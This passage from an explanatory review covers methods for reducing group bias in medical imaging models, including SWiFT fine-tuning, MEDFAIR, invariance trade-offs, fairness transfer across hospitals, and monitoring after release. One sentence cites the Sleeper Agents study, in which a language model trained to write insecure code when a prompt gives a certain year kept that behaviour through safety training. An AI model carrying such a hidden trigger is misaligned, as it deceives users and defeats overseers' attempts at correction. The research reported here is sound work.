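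Their own method, SWiFT, estimates how much each weight contributes to the gap between groups and how much to the diagnosis. It calculates

m = | tanh(importance for the gap / importance for the diagnosis) |,

which lies between 0 and 1, and multiplies each change to that weight by m. Weights that matter mostly for the gap therefore change the most. SWiFT then sets the last-layer weights with the highest m to zero and retrains that layer.

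The table gives counts of results across 16 combinations of dataset, attribute and network design. The gap combines the differences in sensitivity and false-positive rate between two groups.

| Fine-tuning method | Gap shrank | Gap grew | AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, balanced images | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| All weights, balanced images and a penalty on the gap | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Last layer only | 8 | 8 | 11 |
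| SWiFT | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Plain fine-tuning on balanced images gave inconsistent results. For skin tone, the gap grew in all four comparisons, in one case from 0.113 to 0.141. Last-layer retraining reduced the gap in all four skin-tone comparisons but in only two of the eight chest X-ray comparisons. Many of the changes were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so these counts are only a rough guide.

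Yan and colleagues conclude that balanced data alone are not enough to make a model unlearn a strong shortcut. Their experiment supports this, because SWiFT used the same balanced images and did much better than plain fine-tuning. On one skin dataset, SWiFT cut the gap from 0.159 to 0.096 and raised the AUROC from 0.586 to 0.668. But plain fine-tuning never changed the AUROC by more than 0.009, so it may have been too gentle to alter the models much. The comparison also somewhat favours SWiFT, because the researchers chose the length of fine-tuning after seeing results on two of the test datasets.

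*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that a behavior deliberately trained into a language model, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, could persist through later safety training.

### Remedies that harm a group

A method for reducing bias can narrow the gap between groups without helping any of them. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ten such methods with ordinary training, using more than 7,000 trained models and ten sets of medical images, from chest X-rays to brain scans. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-served group or the gap between groups. The result was the same on images from other sources.

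The methods may still work on some kinds of bias. Zong and colleagues compared average ranks across all the datasets, so a method that corrects one kind of bias well and fails on the others would get a middling rank. They think this may explain the result. Rebalancing, for instance, addresses a shortage of cases, but real datasets can also contain wrong labels and shortcuts.

Changing how the final model is chosen was much simpler, and it did help. Developers normally train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one with the best overall score. When the researchers instead chose the version with the highest AUROC for the worst-served group, that group's results improved significantly, with no significant loss in overall AUROC.

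*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) repeated the comparison with 13 methods and tuned ordinary training more carefully. Only two of its seven image datasets are medical, and both contain skin images. The table shows the number of datasets on which each method helped both groups or harmed both, compared with ordinary training. On the rest, one group gained and the other lost. For the two medical datasets, HAM10000 (split by age) and Fitzpatrick17k (split by skin tone), the table also shows the AUROC of the worse-served group and the gap in AUROC between groups.

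| Method | Both groups better | Both groups worse | HAM10000, worse-served group | HAM10000, gap | Fitzpatrick17k, worse-served group | Fitzpatrick17k, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | | 0.847 | 0.041 | 0.884 | 0.029 |
| Data augmentation | 7 | 0 | 0.847 | 0.050 | 0.902 | 0.025 |
| Rebalancing | 2 | 2 | 0.848 | 0.035 | 0.890 | 0.036 |
| Worst-group training | 1 | 5 | 0.840 | 0.050 | 0.901 | 0.019 |
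| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.053 | 0.886 | 0.029 |
| Removing group information | 3 | 1 | 0.817 | 0.062 | 0.897 | 0.029 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0 | 5 | 0.826 | 0.031 | 0.885 | 0.018 |

Worst-group training worked well for skin tone on Fitzpatrick17k and badly for age on HAM10000. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the method alone.

Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by rotating them, had the best record. By the researchers' count, it helped both groups on all seven datasets, although it was not designed to reduce bias. But it narrowed the gap between the groups on only two. On HAM10000 the gap grew, because the better-served group improved while the worse-served group gained nothing on average. Yan and colleagues also point out that some alterations don't suit medical images, such as changing colours, which makes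 little sense for CT scans.

On HAM10000, penalising the AUROC gap between the two groups reduced it from 0.041 to 0.031, but AUROC fell in both groups, from 0.847 to 0.826 in the worse-served group and from 0.888 to 0.856 in the better-served one. Researchers call it "levelling down" when a gap narrows because the better-served group does worse.

Zong and colleagues suggest that how to judge a model depends on what it is used for. When a model allocates something scarce, such as intensive-care beds, giving more to one group leaves less for another, and equality between groups matters in itself. Diagnosing one patient takes nothing from another, so for diagnosis they would prefer the model with the best results for the worst-served group, even if the gap between groups is wider.

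### When removing group information creates new gaps

Some trade-offs follow from arithmetic. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, consider a model whose features have the same distribution in every group, so that nobody could tell the groups apart from them. With one threshold for everyone, such a model must flag the same share of patients in each group. If the true disease rates are π₀ and π₁, the error rates e₀ and e₁ then satisfy

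e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, and the model flags 20% of each. It must miss at least a third of the diseased patients in the first group, and at least half of the patients it flags in the second group must be healthy. These errors would occur even if the images showed the disease perfectly.

Developers can avoid this problem by making the groups' features indistinguishable only among patients with the same diagnosis. The model can then flag more people in the group with more disease, and its sensitivity and specificity will be equal across groups. But if one group's patients tend to arrive with more severe disease, this remedy also hides a real difference, because the model must represent that group's severe cases like the other group's milder ones.

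Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on X-rays from the Stanford dataset. They first removed half of the women with the disease to widen the gap in disease rates between men and women. The table shows the results for fluid in the lungs. The last row compares how far the average predicted risk was from the actual disease rate in men and in women.

| | Ordinary training | Sex removed for all patients together | Sex removed within each diagnosis |
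|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the disease | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUROC for predicting sex from the features | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in the share flagged | 15 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Gap in error rates | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Gap in the accuracy of average risk | 1 point | 10 points | 7 points |

Both remedies narrowed the gap in error rates with almost no loss in AUROC, but they made the risk estimates less trustworthy. A ten-point calibration gap means that if the average estimate is right for men, it is off by ten percentage points for women. A hospital that uses the model only to flag patients might accept this tradeoff, but one that tells patients their risk probably should not.

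The harm was much larger in some non-medical tabular datasets. In one of them, removing group information for all people together lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the gap in error rates from 5 to 31 points. None of the methods removed group information completely. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits partly because their methods also left much of it in place. They advise reducing group information to the minimum needed for accurate diagnosis.

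### Gaps that reopen at another hospital

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tested whether a model stays fair outside the setting where its bias was reduced. The researchers trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Worst-group training and removing group information could close this gap in Boston while keeping a similar AUROC.

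They then tested the models on images from five other collections. Models with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In eight of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston usually had smaller gaps elsewhere too. In three others, this link was positive but weak, and in the remaining five, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Closing a gap in Boston is therefore useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will be fair elsewhere.

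A gap reopens when the move affects groups differently. For any error rate,

new gap = old gap + (change in one group − change in the other).

In one example, a model trained at Stanford wrongly marked ill men and ill women as healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston images, this error became 3.9 points more common in women and 0.8 points more common in men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Reducing the Stanford gap further could not have prevented this, because it was already close to zero.

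Which fairness properties carry over to another hospital depends on how the hospitals differ. Parikh and colleagues prove that if only the disease rates differ, and diseased and healthy patients in each group look the same as before, then equal error rates stay equal. This is because the model's sensitivity depends on what diseased patients look like, not on how many there are. By contrast, a model that flags equal shares of each group will stop doing so when the disease rates change. In their experiments with tabular data, the gap between the shares flagged rose from 2 to 19 points as they made the disease rates more unequal. Error rates that they had equalised within each diagnosis stayed about as close as before.

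Real hospitals rarely differ in only one way. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) used statistical tests to find which parts of the data had changed in two medical applications. Some of the changes were more complex than researchers often assume. The Boston study also found significant differences between sites in both the disease rates and the images.

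Developers can still improve their chances of a small gap at a new hospital before they see its data. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and attribute, choosing the Boston model whose features revealed least about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, removing group information transferred best. This doesn't contradict Parikh and colleagues' warning, because the models compared here also had to keep a good AUROC, which rules out the most destructive forms of removal. SWiFT's results are also encouraging, since all its test images came from outside datasets.

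### When retraining works

Retraining has worked best when developers knew what caused the bias and had labels that did not share it, as with the relabelled care-management algorithm and the planted gaps in artificial brain scans. Fine-tuning also made the triage language model described earlier less sensitive to a patient's background.

Retraining has worked less well when developers had to guess the cause of the bias, as in the pacemaker experiment, which used a discovered group as a proxy for the pacemaker. When the cause is a known shortcut, the developer needs training cases in which the shortcut would give the wrong diagnosis. If one group has too few patients, new cases from that group will help more than copies of the old ones.

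The developer also needs test cases without the old shortcut or the old labelling errors, because otherwise a successful repair can look like a loss of accuracy.

Some problems can be fixed without retraining. According to *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a model at a new hospital may still rank patients well while its probabilities become wrong. The hospital can then recalibrate the model by applying a formula that converts its scores into accurate risks. But a single formula for all patients can't correct errors that differ between groups. If a score of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 20% in men and 10% in women, and the two groups are the same size, recalibration will change the score to 15%, which is wrong for both.

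### Monitoring after release

Bias can also return after a repair as patients, equipment and treatments change. The most extensive evidence comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The researchers trained models on 2013 data to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days of surgery, then compared the models' performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

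The gaps between groups changed over time, both in the original models and in models updated to maintain overall performance. When the gaps were stable, an update could widen them, narrow them or leave them unchanged. When they were already shifting, updates restored fairness in some cases and reduced it in others. Updates affected overall performance more than they affected the gaps, so a hospital that monitored only overall performance could consider an update successful and miss the harm to one group.

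The study tested models that predict risk from records, and image or language models may drift differently. Its updates weren't designed to close the gaps, so it doesn't show how well a targeted update would work.

Few hospitals have enough patients to monitor this closely on their own. If a hospital performs 2,000 operations a quarter, 2% of patients develop pneumonia, and one group makes up 10% of patients, the hospital will see about four cases in that group each quarter. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 65% takes about 70 cases in each group, or more than four years of data. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% would take over 50 years. Hospitals would have to pool their results to notice such changes in time, but pooling can hide a problem that affects only one of them.

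Doctors' responses to the model can complicate monitoring further. If a warning leads them to prevent the pneumonia, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. If they order more tests for flagged patients, they will find more disease in those patients and less in the ones the model missed, so the model's sensitivity will look higher than it is. A hospital can check for the second problem by testing a random sample of patients the model did not flag.
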